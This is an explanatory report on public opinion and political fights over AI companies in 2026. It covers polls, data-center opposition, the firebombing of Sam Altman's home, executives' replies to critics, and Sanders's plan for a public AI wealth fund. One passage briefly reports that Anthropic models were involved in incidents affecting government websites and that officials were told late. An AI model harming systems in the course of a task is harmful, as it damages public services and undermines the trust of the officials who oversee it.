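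People in high-income households use AI at work far more than people in low-income ones. In Quinnipiac's poll, 62 percent of employed people in households earning over $200,000 used it for their jobs, compared with 11 percent of those in households earning under $50,000. Low earners hear about AI mainly as a threat, and many have benefited little from it.

### Do "oligarchs" move voters?

In April 2025 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, advised her party to stop talking about "oligarchy" because the word meant little to people outside the coasts. Sanders replied that Americans were not as dumb as she thought. A randomized message test could settle whether the word works with voters. Researchers would randomly assign voters to read an attack on AI oligarchs, a warning about jobs, safety or electricity bills, or nothing, then ask everyone the same questions about candidates or policies.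 Random assignment would let them attribute differences in the answers to the message. Campaigns and super PACs commonly run such tests in private, but nobody appears to have published one on AI.

The closest evidence on populist language comes from outside AI. In autumn 2024 the Center for Working-Class Politics, a research group that works with the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, had YouGov show 1,000 Pennsylvanians different messages from Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. A strongly worded attack on billionaires, big corporations and the politicians who serve them did best, and a warning that Trump threatened democracy did worst. These results call for some caution because the sponsors wanted Democrats to campaign this way and the test covered only one state and one candidate.

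The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters in a June survey preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative, with little difference between the parties. Overriding state AI laws, which much of the industry wants, had the least support of the proposals tested. The institute itself favors regulation. Its survey compared policies, not arguments for them, so the results cannot show whether anger at billionaires would increase support for the standards.

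Ordinary polls at least show which complaints both parties share. In the ABC poll, 73 percent of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans agreed on each. The parties differed more on economic inequality, the complaint closest to the word "oligarch", with 66 percent of Democrats but only 36 percent of Republicans seeing a high risk of AI increasing it.

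Fewer people worry about extinction than about jobs when the question is strictly worded. A third of adults saw a high risk of extinction, although 73 percent told Quinnipiac in September that they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When Quinnipiac asked which was more worrying, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Sanders has moved toward the second fear during 2026. The 52 percent are not necessarily thinking of billionaires, since criminals and hostile governments could also use AI this way.

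When people describe AI in their own words, they rarely mention its owners. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded 1,087 adults talking about AI, and their most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation. A few remarked that even the builders did not seem to feel in control. Fox's voters, asked for their feelings about AI, mostly gave answers such as "innovative", "a bad idea" or "dangerous". They answered this way partly because the question was about the technology. Still, if the oligarch charge had taken hold, one might expect more people to raise it unprompted.

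A complaint that most people already agree with may also change few votes. Someone who is sure AI will destroy jobs learns little from a speech about it. A less familiar argument about who controls the companies could have more effect or just confuse people, and the share of people who agree with it in a poll doesn't show which.

### How much AI counts in elections

Most voters are concerned about AI, but very few consider it a priority. In May 2026, 1 percent of respondents to Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), which covers the most competitive House districts, chose AI from a list of issues, while 15 percent chose government corruption. Critics who present AI companies as an example of corruption may therefore reach more voters than those who present AI as a separate issue.

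By autumn, candidates' positions on AI seemed to matter more to voters. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on September 29, 71 percent preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. But people who prefer such candidates can still vote on prices or immigration, and asking about one issue at a time makes it look more important than it will be in the voting booth.

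Neither party has won voters' trust on AI. In October's ABC poll, 49 percent of adults said neither party would handle it better, the highest share for any of 13 issues, followed by corruption at 41 percent. Democrats led Republicans on AI by 26 percent to 19. Pew Research Center (2026) had found in July that 51 percent agreed with neither party's AI policies. Voters in Fox's April poll favored Democrats 51 to 46, but nearly all of them picked a party, so the result doesn't show how weak the preference was.

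Two-thirds of adults in the ABC poll, including 54 percent of Republicans, thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In an Associated Press-NORC poll the same month, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In September, Quinnipiac found 86 percent in favor of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development (Claims Journal, 2026, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*). Support this broad usually shrinks once opponents start to campaign against a particular bill.

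### Data centers

In the ABC poll, 66 percent of adults opposed building new data centers in the United States, and 72 percent opposed one in their own community. If people objected only to having a data center nearby, far fewer would oppose building them elsewhere. WOND Radio's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), which carries the full version of the story, reports local opposition of 81 percent among Democrats, 76 percent among independents and 58 percent among Republicans. Local opposition was higher in rural areas (78 percent) than in cities (69 percent).

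UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reports a September poll of 1,000 people in which 65 percent opposed a local data center, 11 percent supported one, and about a quarter were neutral. Even the strongest MAGA supporters were opposed, by 42 percent to 25, so they disagree with Trump on this issue, though they support more data centers nationally.

The reasons people give are mostly practical. Quinnipiac offered the opponents in its March poll three reasons, and 72 percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. People in the UMass poll also mentioned general distrust of AI and the industry. Concern about AI's effect on the environment has grown over the past year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), which reports another AP-NORC poll.

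Communities have acted on these views. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of U.S. data center projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, though only $18 billion of that was blocked outright. It counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the next three months. Of the elected officials who had publicly opposed a project, 55 percent were Republicans, so the opposition crosses party lines among officials as well as in polls.

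In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data center linked to Amazon after residents packed its meetings. Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis in September, and Microsoft dropped one in Caledonia, Wisconsin, a few weeks later. In December the council of Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, voted 7 to 0 against a data center, although Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator, had lobbied for it and warned that the federal government would soon override local objections.

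These cases, and the local moratoriums that Sanders counts, show that people act on the opposition found in polls, but they are weaker evidence of how common it is. Data Center Watch looks for disputes, so it misses the places that accepted a data center without one, and the people who come to council meetings are usually the angriest. A rejected developer can also try again, as in Tucson, where the company redesigned its project to do without the city's water and continued.

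## How have AI company leaders answered in public?

AI company leaders rarely answer the charge of oligarchy. Instead, they deny that AI will do the harm people fear, attack those who warn about it, or argue that America has to beat China. Sam Altman has admitted that the fear is justified and promised that ordinary people will control the technology. The leaders' answers often contradict each other, partly because they are arguing among themselves as much as with Sanders or Bannon. None of these answers has clearly won over a leading critic or improved public opinion.

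### "These people are wrong"

In a CNBC interview in May 2026, Jeff Bezos said that workers feared AI because "all these smart people" kept predicting job losses, and added, "These people are wrong." He expected AI to "elevate" workers. IBTimes UK's *New Survey Reveals Most Workers Expect AI to Eliminate Jobs* reported his remarks alongside Amazon's plan to cut 30,000 jobs from a workforce of about 1.58 million.

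Those cuts are weaker evidence against Bezos than they seem. Andy Jassy, who succeeded him as chief executive, said in October 2025 that the first round was not really driven by AI, "not right now at least". But Jassy had told staff in June that he expected AI to shrink the company's office workforce within a few years, so Bezos was contradicting him. The "smart people" also include other AI executives. Sanders took most of his predictions about jobs from Amodei, Musk and Suleyman, and Bezos offered no more evidence for his forecast than they had for theirs.

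Reassurance is also hard to believe from an executive who is laying people off. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, laid off about 1,000 employees in early May and said the company had to rely on AI to keep up the quality of its service. He angered many people by calling workers in middle management, finance, legal and auditing jobs "measurers."

### Attacking the critics

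Executives and investors have used harsher language about people who warn of catastrophe. In autumn 2025 Peter Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. The Washington Post, which obtained recordings, reported that he called people who want to restrain technology "legionnaires of the Antichrist". His examples included the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Thiel thinks the Antichrist would win power by promising safety from disaster, so he fears a world government set up to stop AI more than he fears AI.

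The insult has some substance, because a treaty that stopped everyone from building superintelligence would need inspectors with a great deal of power over data centers in every country. But a treaty between states does not require a world government, and the insult was unlikely to impress religious conservatives who already think of AI as a false god.

"Doomer", a mocking word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, is the more common insult. Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* compared supporters of AI regulation to supporters of Prohibition, which both sincere Baptists and profiteering bootleggers wanted. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it scared officials into writing rules that would suit it. Jensen Huang said on a podcast in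 January 2026 that respected people had done damage with a "doomer narrative", and questioned the motives of chief executives who ask governments for regulation.

Sacks's accusation resembles the populists' own, since he too described a rich company that bends government to its interests. But it doesn't address most of what Sanders and Bannon complain about. Neither of them wants rules that protect Anthropic, and workers' fears about their jobs aren't part of anyone's regulatory strategy. Huang and Sacks also had a financial interest in AI, Huang through chip sales and Sacks through his investments.

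Attacks can also backfire. In November 2025, Pope Leo XIV asked AI developers to use moral judgment in their work. Andreessen mocked him online, then deleted the post after an outcry.

### The race with China

On May 8, 2025, Altman told a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race" that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Two years earlier he had suggested to another Senate committee that the government license such models. OpenAI has also defended training on copyrighted work, which Sanders calls theft. In March 2025 it told the White House that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American ones could not use such work.

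Other leaders disagree about what the race with China requires. Huang argues that America wins by selling chips to China, because Chinese developers will then depend on American technology. In January 2026 Amodei compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". A leader who cites the race therefore still has to show that his preferred policy would help.

### The firebombing of Altman's home

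Altman made his best-known concession after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his San Francisco home shortly before 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, setting an exterior gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside", according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, who had a jug of kerosene, incendiary devices and a document about AI. Nobody was hurt.

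California prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors allege that he traveled from Texas to kill Altman. They charged him with using explosives to damage property and possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that includes firebombs under federal law.

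He pleaded not guilty in the state case. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called it "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026) and later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. In June, police were trying to identify a young woman they suspected of helping him, who had asked his hotel for a late checkout on his behalf (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

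ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that, as of July 8, Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment in place of prosecution, but his lawyers were not asking for it. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, when prosecutors would have to show that they had enough evidence for a trial.

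Some reports of a second attack were probably mistaken. Someone fired a shot from a car near Altman's house early on April 12, and *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counted this as the second attack in three days. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a gun, and OpenAI told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman.

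### Was the motive extinction or oligarchy?

The published evidence points mainly to fear of extinction. Moreno-Gama wrote of "our impending extinction" in the document he was carrying. For months, posts on a Substack blog in his name had warned that AI could "lead to human extinction", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*. He expressed the same fear in January to a journalist from Longview Investigations, who had found him on a Stop AI chat server under the name "Butlerian Jihad", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Newsday (2026) reported that his lawyer also said he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures to address the danger of AI".

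He was hostile to executives too. He carried a list of AI company executives' names and addresses, and on his blog he made personal accusations against Altman without evidence. According to RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported that he had suggested "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs" in an online chat months before. He meant Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024, and whom some people who hate the industry treat as a hero.

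That remark is the closest link to populist anger at the rich. But in the passages that prosecutors and reporters have quoted, Moreno-Gama does not dwell on Altman's money or his influence over government. He seems to have singled out executives because he believed their work would kill everyone. The FBI had not released the whole document by May, so this reading could change. If he was psychotic, neither kind of rhetoric may explain much.

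Another attack that month fits the populist complaints better. Someone fired 13 rounds at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had backed a data center, and left a note reading "No data centers". Researchers at Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative counted at least six cases within a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policies or data centers. Local officials are much easier to reach than billionaires. Other opponents acted peacefully. The same month, voters in a town of 12,000 near St. Louis removed every incumbent on the ballot after the council approved a data center.

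### Who should lower the temperature?

On the afternoon after the firebombing, Altman published a blog post with a photo of his husband and their toddler, hoping the image would dissuade the next attacker. He wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" because society was going through perhaps its largest change ever, and he asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

Altman also suggested that words had contributed to the attack. The New Yorker had just published a long investigation of him, which he called "incendiary", and he wrote that he had underestimated the power of "words and narratives", according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home*. The article probably did not cause the attack, because Moreno-Gama's fears were months old by then and he had checked into a San Francisco hotel on April 6, four days before the attack.

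Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, blamed safety advocates for the attack. "The doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite," he wrote, as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. The advocates condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. The campaign groups Pause AI and Stop AI both said the suspect had never been a member, according to Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Pause AI acknowledged that he had posted 34 messages on its public forum, one of which it had flagged as ambiguous.

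Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI, did not accept that safety advocates were to blame. But he said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a reason for extreme action, so preventing radicalization has to be a constant effort. This seems right, because a person who believes that a company will kill everyone may conclude that ordinary morality no longer applies. A movement that spreads this belief should argue against that conclusion.

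In Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, the columnist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, pointed out that in 2015 Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Newton thought it strange to spend a decade warning the public and then ask it to calm down. He condemned the violence but thought such warnings should cause peaceful alarm.

### Promises of wider control

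In the same post, Altman came closer than most of his rivals to answering the charge of oligarchy. He said that power over AI should not become too concentrated, and that "the democratic process" had to remain more powerful than companies. He compared the industry's power struggles to the Ring of Power, which corrupts its owners in *The Lord of the Rings*.

Newton agreed with Altman about democracy, then listed what OpenAI had done when legislatures tried to regulate it. The company lobbied against a California bill on AI safety standards, which the governor vetoed, and lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. It also supported an Illinois bill that would protect AI developers from liability for serious harm if they published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Newton partly conceded that lobbying is a normal part of democracy, but a company that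 helps write the limits on its own liability can't expect critics to believe it when it says voters are in charge.

OpenAI executives also turned the charge of elitism against Anthropic. In a memo to staff that April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote that Anthropic's story rested on fear and on the idea that "a small group of elites should control AI". Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called this a caricature. Dresser's charge resembles Bannon's, though his would also apply to OpenAI.

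### "Some bad things"

Altman made a more damaging version of the argument in October 2026, in an interview for the first edition of Politico's technology newsletter, Decoded. He said society should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people "having the agency" to use it.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, Altman would not give up AI's benefits in return for a guarantee against hacks, scams and misuse, because he expected people to do far more good than harm with it. The harms he would accept did not include the worst risks, such as a serious loss of human control. He also argued with Anthropic again, saying that some people think AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share out the gains, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". An Anthropic spokesperson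 replied that the rules the company proposes would cover only the most advanced models.

Sanders shared a clip of the remark on October 5 and asked Altman which bad things he had in mind. The News International's *US politician slams Sam Altman over 'accept some bad things happening' remark* (2026) reported that Sanders's suggestions included the loss of tens of millions of jobs, mass surveillance, a mental health crisis among children and "mass extinction". Sanders added, "Let's not wait to find out," and again called for a pause.

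Including extinction was unfair, because Altman had ruled out accepting that kind of risk. The other questions were reasonable. Altman named hacks and scams but didn't say how much harm would be too much, or how the people harmed could refuse. Societies accept deaths from cars in return for mobility, but legislatures set speed limits and courts hold careless drivers liable.

Ro Khanna attacked this point, telling Axios, "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe." The executive has talked more about democratic control than any other AI executive, but in this sentence he seemed to be deciding for everyone.

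### Why Washington lost patience

By late October, even politicians who liked the industry wanted its leaders to talk less. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) cited sources close to the White House and Congress, many of them anonymous, who called the executives a political liability. Lawmakers complained that the leaders switched between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same appearance.

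Republicans were as blunt as Democrats. Senator John Curtis of Utah said the executives were "tripping over their own shoelaces" and that he could hardly imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political money and its data centers, and said Americans hated seeing Trump "cozying up to tech billionaires".

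Administration officials had two complaints about Anthropic:

- **Late disclosure.** Amodei attended Trump's meeting with AI executives on September 29 without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on October 8 and published an account the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official said.
- **A confusing bill.** Anthropic then proposed an AI safety bill that included federal preemption of state laws, which it had broadly opposed. The bill also defined a catastrophe as an incident that caused at least 50 deaths, which struck many people as callous. The company's head of public affairs later withdrew parts of it.

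Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies as soon as it finished reviewing the incidents, and that it was helping Trump's AI task force design a reporting process. AI companies say the existing process is unclear. The complaint about the 50 deaths was weak, because California and other states already define AI catastrophes by a number of deaths. Anthropic's change on preemption was harder to explain, because critics had treated its support for state laws as evidence that it differed from its rivals.

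Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, responded to a blog post by OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, by saying that the company's policy proposals were vague and that it ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating AI. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had worked with both parties, the administration and state governments, and was "talking with people around the country" about AI's benefits.

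Curi advised the executives to "do less", but not all of the complaints from Washington support this. Moreno thought that Amodei said too much about danger, while the officials who dealt with the September incidents thought he had told them too little. If the companies said less, Congress might face fewer awkward headlines, but the public would also know less about what the companies' systems had done, which neither Sanders nor Bannon wants.

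### Did any of the answers work?

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment testing these answers on voters, so the evidence is indirect. Quinnipiac's measure of whether AI will do more harm than good barely moved between March and September 2026, while Altman acknowledged the fear of AI, Bezos denied it and others attacked the doomers. Curi cited the October ABC poll as a sign that the companies' outreach had failed, though opinion might have been worse without that outreach. Navigator's polls showed a better balance of opinion in October than in September, after several leaders had promised to slow down. But the White House meeting in the same period may also have affected opinion, and a change over one month may not last.

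Critics have mostly quoted the leaders' concessions against them. Sanders builds his speeches on what the executives say about job losses and danger, so each new admission strengthens his case. He gave the leaders some credit only for the September promises to slow down, which committed the companies to act, and he called even those promises insufficient.

Arguments about competition with China did better with the officials who could block new rules. Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson both cited the race with China as a reason to reject limits on AI, though they had their own reasons and might have done so without encouragement from executives. Altman had warned senators in 2025 that strict rules would cost America its lead. When he and the other heads of AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump turned them down on much the same grounds.

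## What have the companies offered to share with the public?

AI companies and their founders have offered the public a small share of their stock, ideas for new taxes, protection from higher electricity bills and very large charitable gifts. Little of this is binding. Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of every large AI company and to vote the shares.

### Sanders's plan for half

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times op-ed of June 1, 2026, Sanders compared the human work used to train AI to Alaska's oil, a public resource whose wealth the public should share. On June 18 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would make companies pay a one-time tax in stock.

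The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, explains in *An End to AI Competition* that a company with 100 shares would create 100 new ones and give them to the Treasury. Existing owners would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company. Whenever the company issued more shares, even to pay employees, the Treasury would get an equal number.

The tax applies to each class of stock separately, so the government would also receive half of any shares that carry extra votes. If Meta's AI business kept Meta's share structure, Zuckerberg's 61 percent of the votes would fall to about 30 percent.

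The tax would cover any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics. That includes Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, and the government would take half of the AI part only. By comparison, AT&T needed about two years to break itself up after its 1982 settlement with the government.

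Seven commissioners would manage the shares. The president would pick them from lists drawn up by congressional leaders and could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. No more than four could belong to one party. The op-ed had promised the government "equal representation" on each company's board, but the bill gives it only as many seats as its shares can elect. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority but could not pass one alone. Its directors would put goals such as worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

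Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's value on payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing. Congress would set the amount of any check. The bill doesn't specify where the cash would come from. OpenAI and Anthropic pay no dividends, the big technology companies pay dividends worth far less than 5 percent of their value, and the bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares.

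Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors who proposed the idea that Sanders adopted, expect the fund to sell shares regularly. They argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the fund would own so much stock that selling some would not weaken its influence. But if it sold 5 percent of its shares every year to cover the whole payout, its 50 percent stake would shrink to about 30 percent in ten years.

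The bill had no other sponsor and went to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It has not become law.

### What Altman accepted

Altman asked to see Sanders within days of the op-ed, and they talked for nearly an hour in Sanders's Senate office. Altman said he also wanted the public to have equity in AI companies and would work with Sanders to promote the general idea, but he could not support 50 percent. The Associated Press's *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (2026) attributes this account to people with knowledge of the conversation.

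Altman had been privately pitching a government stake to administration officials well before Sanders announced his plan, Fortune (2026) reported. Under Altman's proposal, companies would voluntarily give up some shares, and the government would pass any dividends on to the public, according to NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring 'Pieces'*.

President Trump liked this idea. On June 5 he told reporters that companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the public in what would almost become "a partnership with the American public", and that people were "going to like it better" if the companies did so. He also said that his voters and Sanders's were not far apart on economics. He announced that all the large AI companies would come to the White House to discuss the idea, probably the next week. Some of them had heard nothing about it, according to the Washington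 Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. NOTUS reported that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration.

In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same share to a fund modeled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the talks were very preliminary and that the deal would probably need an act of Congress. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt, and one who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win favor with the administration.

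The timing supports the investors' suspicion, because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Altman had pitched the idea privately before, which suggests a longer-standing interest, though those pitches also went to officials with power over his company.

By late October, neither Sanders's plan nor Altman's had produced a public stake. Hornstein reported in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some state pension funds were likely to profit from AI sooner, because they had invested in Anthropic before it went public. Those gains would help public employees and the taxpayers who back their pensions, but most Americans do not belong to such a fund.

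### What a share would be worth

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). The table shows each person's share of different public holdings, split among about 342 million Americans or 740,000 Alaskans, assuming a 5 percent annual payout, the rate in Sanders's bill.

| Public holding | Total value | Value per person | 5% yearly payout per person |
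|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI (Altman's offer) | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 50% of OpenAI | $426 billion | $1,246 | $62 |
| 50% of all covered companies (Sanders's estimate) | $7 trillion | $20,468 | $1,023 |
| Alaska Permanent Fund | $89 billion | about $120,000 | about $6,000 |

The $7 trillion estimate comes from *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. OpenAI would supply only about 6 percent of it. Nvidia alone was worth about $5 trillion in June, so the payment of more than $1,000 that Sanders promises depends mostly on chip and cloud companies rather than chatbot makers. It also depends on the companies' shares keeping their price after the government took half the votes, which is unlikely.

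Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund's payments would fall with its value. The progressive economist Dean Baker objected that Sanders might be building the fund on a badly overvalued asset, Common Dreams reported.

Alaska has shown that a public dividend can last, with a fund that has existed for 50 years and has paid residents directly for decades. But a large fund does not guarantee a large check. Alaskans received $3,284 each in 2022 but only $1,000 in 2025, because state politicians decide the amount and spend most of the yearly payout on running the government. Congress could do the same with an AI fund.

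Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that Alaska's fund started with money that belonged to the state. Alaska invested its oil revenue in a wide range of assets, while Sanders's fund would hold shares in one industry and take them from their owners.

### Could the government take the shares?

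The law professor Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that Sanders's plan would violate the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. Somin writes that calling the plan a tax doesn't change this, because otherwise the government could take over a house by demanding a tax payable in the right to use the land. He adds that people whose work the companies took illegally should sue for damages, since the fund would not compensate them specifically.

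Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply by citing a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed its oyster beds. The case supports their claim that a government can collect taxes in something other than cash, but it is a much weaker precedent for taking half of a company along with half the votes.

Unlike Maryland, Congress must also divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. The modern Supreme Court has made this rule the most important limit on the federal taxing power, according to Glogower's *Constitutional Limits to the Taxing Power* (2024). Congress could not divide a tax on a few dozen companies that way, which is presumably why the bill describes the tax as one on AI "activity", not on ownership. The bill would probably lose in court, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on a federal tax payable in voting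 stock. Altman's version avoids both problems because it is voluntary.

### An owner that is also the regulator

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier agree that the concentration of power among tech oligarchs is AI's most urgent risk. But in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that public ownership would give the government the same interests as the companies. A fund that owned half of Nvidia would gain when the company sold more chips, whether or not the sales were wise. As an example, they say the Norwegian government's dependence on oil companies has held back action on the climate. Norway is a mixed example, because it has also taxed carbon emissions from its oil platforms since 1991.

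Sanders's bill tries to prevent this by requiring the fund's directors to put the public interest ahead of profit. But pressure would come from Congress as well as the commission, because once voters received a yearly check, members of Congress would have a reason to protect AI share prices.

Supporters of the plan also have to trust future presidents. Somin asks whether progressives want someone like Trump to control the AI industry. The bill protects the commission's members from dismissal, but that protection may not hold. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of independent commissions with similar protections while their lawsuits continued. The American Action Forum adds that directors with the same instructions would sit on the boards of competing companies. The bill bars the commission from coordinating competitors, but that rule would be hard to enforce.

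A small stake would create much of the same conflict of interest without giving the public a meaningful vote. OpenAI's foundation alone appoints the company's board, so a 5 percent holder could not elect a director. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect a voluntary deal to bring nonvoting shares, which a later administration could give back. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* argues that even a minority stake gives a government control when officials also have political influence over the business. Both can be right, because officials can privately pressure a company even if the public has no formal say in it.

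Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* suggests that the companies might gain by giving up a little equity, which could cost them less than strict regulation or an antitrust case. A government that owned 5 percent of OpenAI would lose money by delaying one of the company's models.

### Taxes

Nathan Sanders and Schneier propose taxing the companies instead, for example on the electricity their data centers use. They also want governments to build AI models, as Swiss public institutions did with Apertus. Apertus cannot match the latest commercial models, but its makers have been open about how they trained it.

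Both OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed taxes and public wealth funds. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. It also suggested shifting taxes from wages toward capital and testing a four-day week at full pay. Amodei suggested in May 2025 that AI companies might pay the government about 3 percent of their revenue. Later that year, Anthropic listed taxes on AI use and national wealth funds among possible responses to job losses. Axios reports that a more recent Anthropic paper supported investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens.

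These are policy ideas, and neither company has to pay anything unless Congress acts. Sanders's bill overstates them by citing them as industry support for his fund. Anthropic presented its list as options to study, and Elon Musk, whom the bill also cites, had called only for the government to send people checks. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance, responded "JUST. TAX. THEM." to the talk of government stakes.

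### Electricity bills

When a utility builds power plants and lines for a data center, it usually recovers part of the cost from all its customers. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, and in February Anthropic promised to cover the electricity price increases its data centers caused. On March 4, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Musk's xAI signed a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" at the White House.

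There is no penalty for breaking the pledge, but Ohio has had binding rules since July 2025. Its regulators require large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

A company that keeps its promise can still push up other people's electricity bills, because its demand raises the wholesale price of power. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, attributed $9.3 billion of one year's costs to data centers. A company cannot easily refund its share of such an increase to the households that paid it.

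Josh Hawley was not satisfied either. Three months after the White House ceremony, he told the Associated Press that Congress should stop new data centers until companies agreed to pay for their own electricity, grids and water.

### Giving fortunes away

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. At the November 20 share price, that would be about $16 billion each and $112 billion in all, more than twice the value of the OpenAI stake that Altman discussed. They cannot yet sell most of their shares, so it is too early to know how much they will give.

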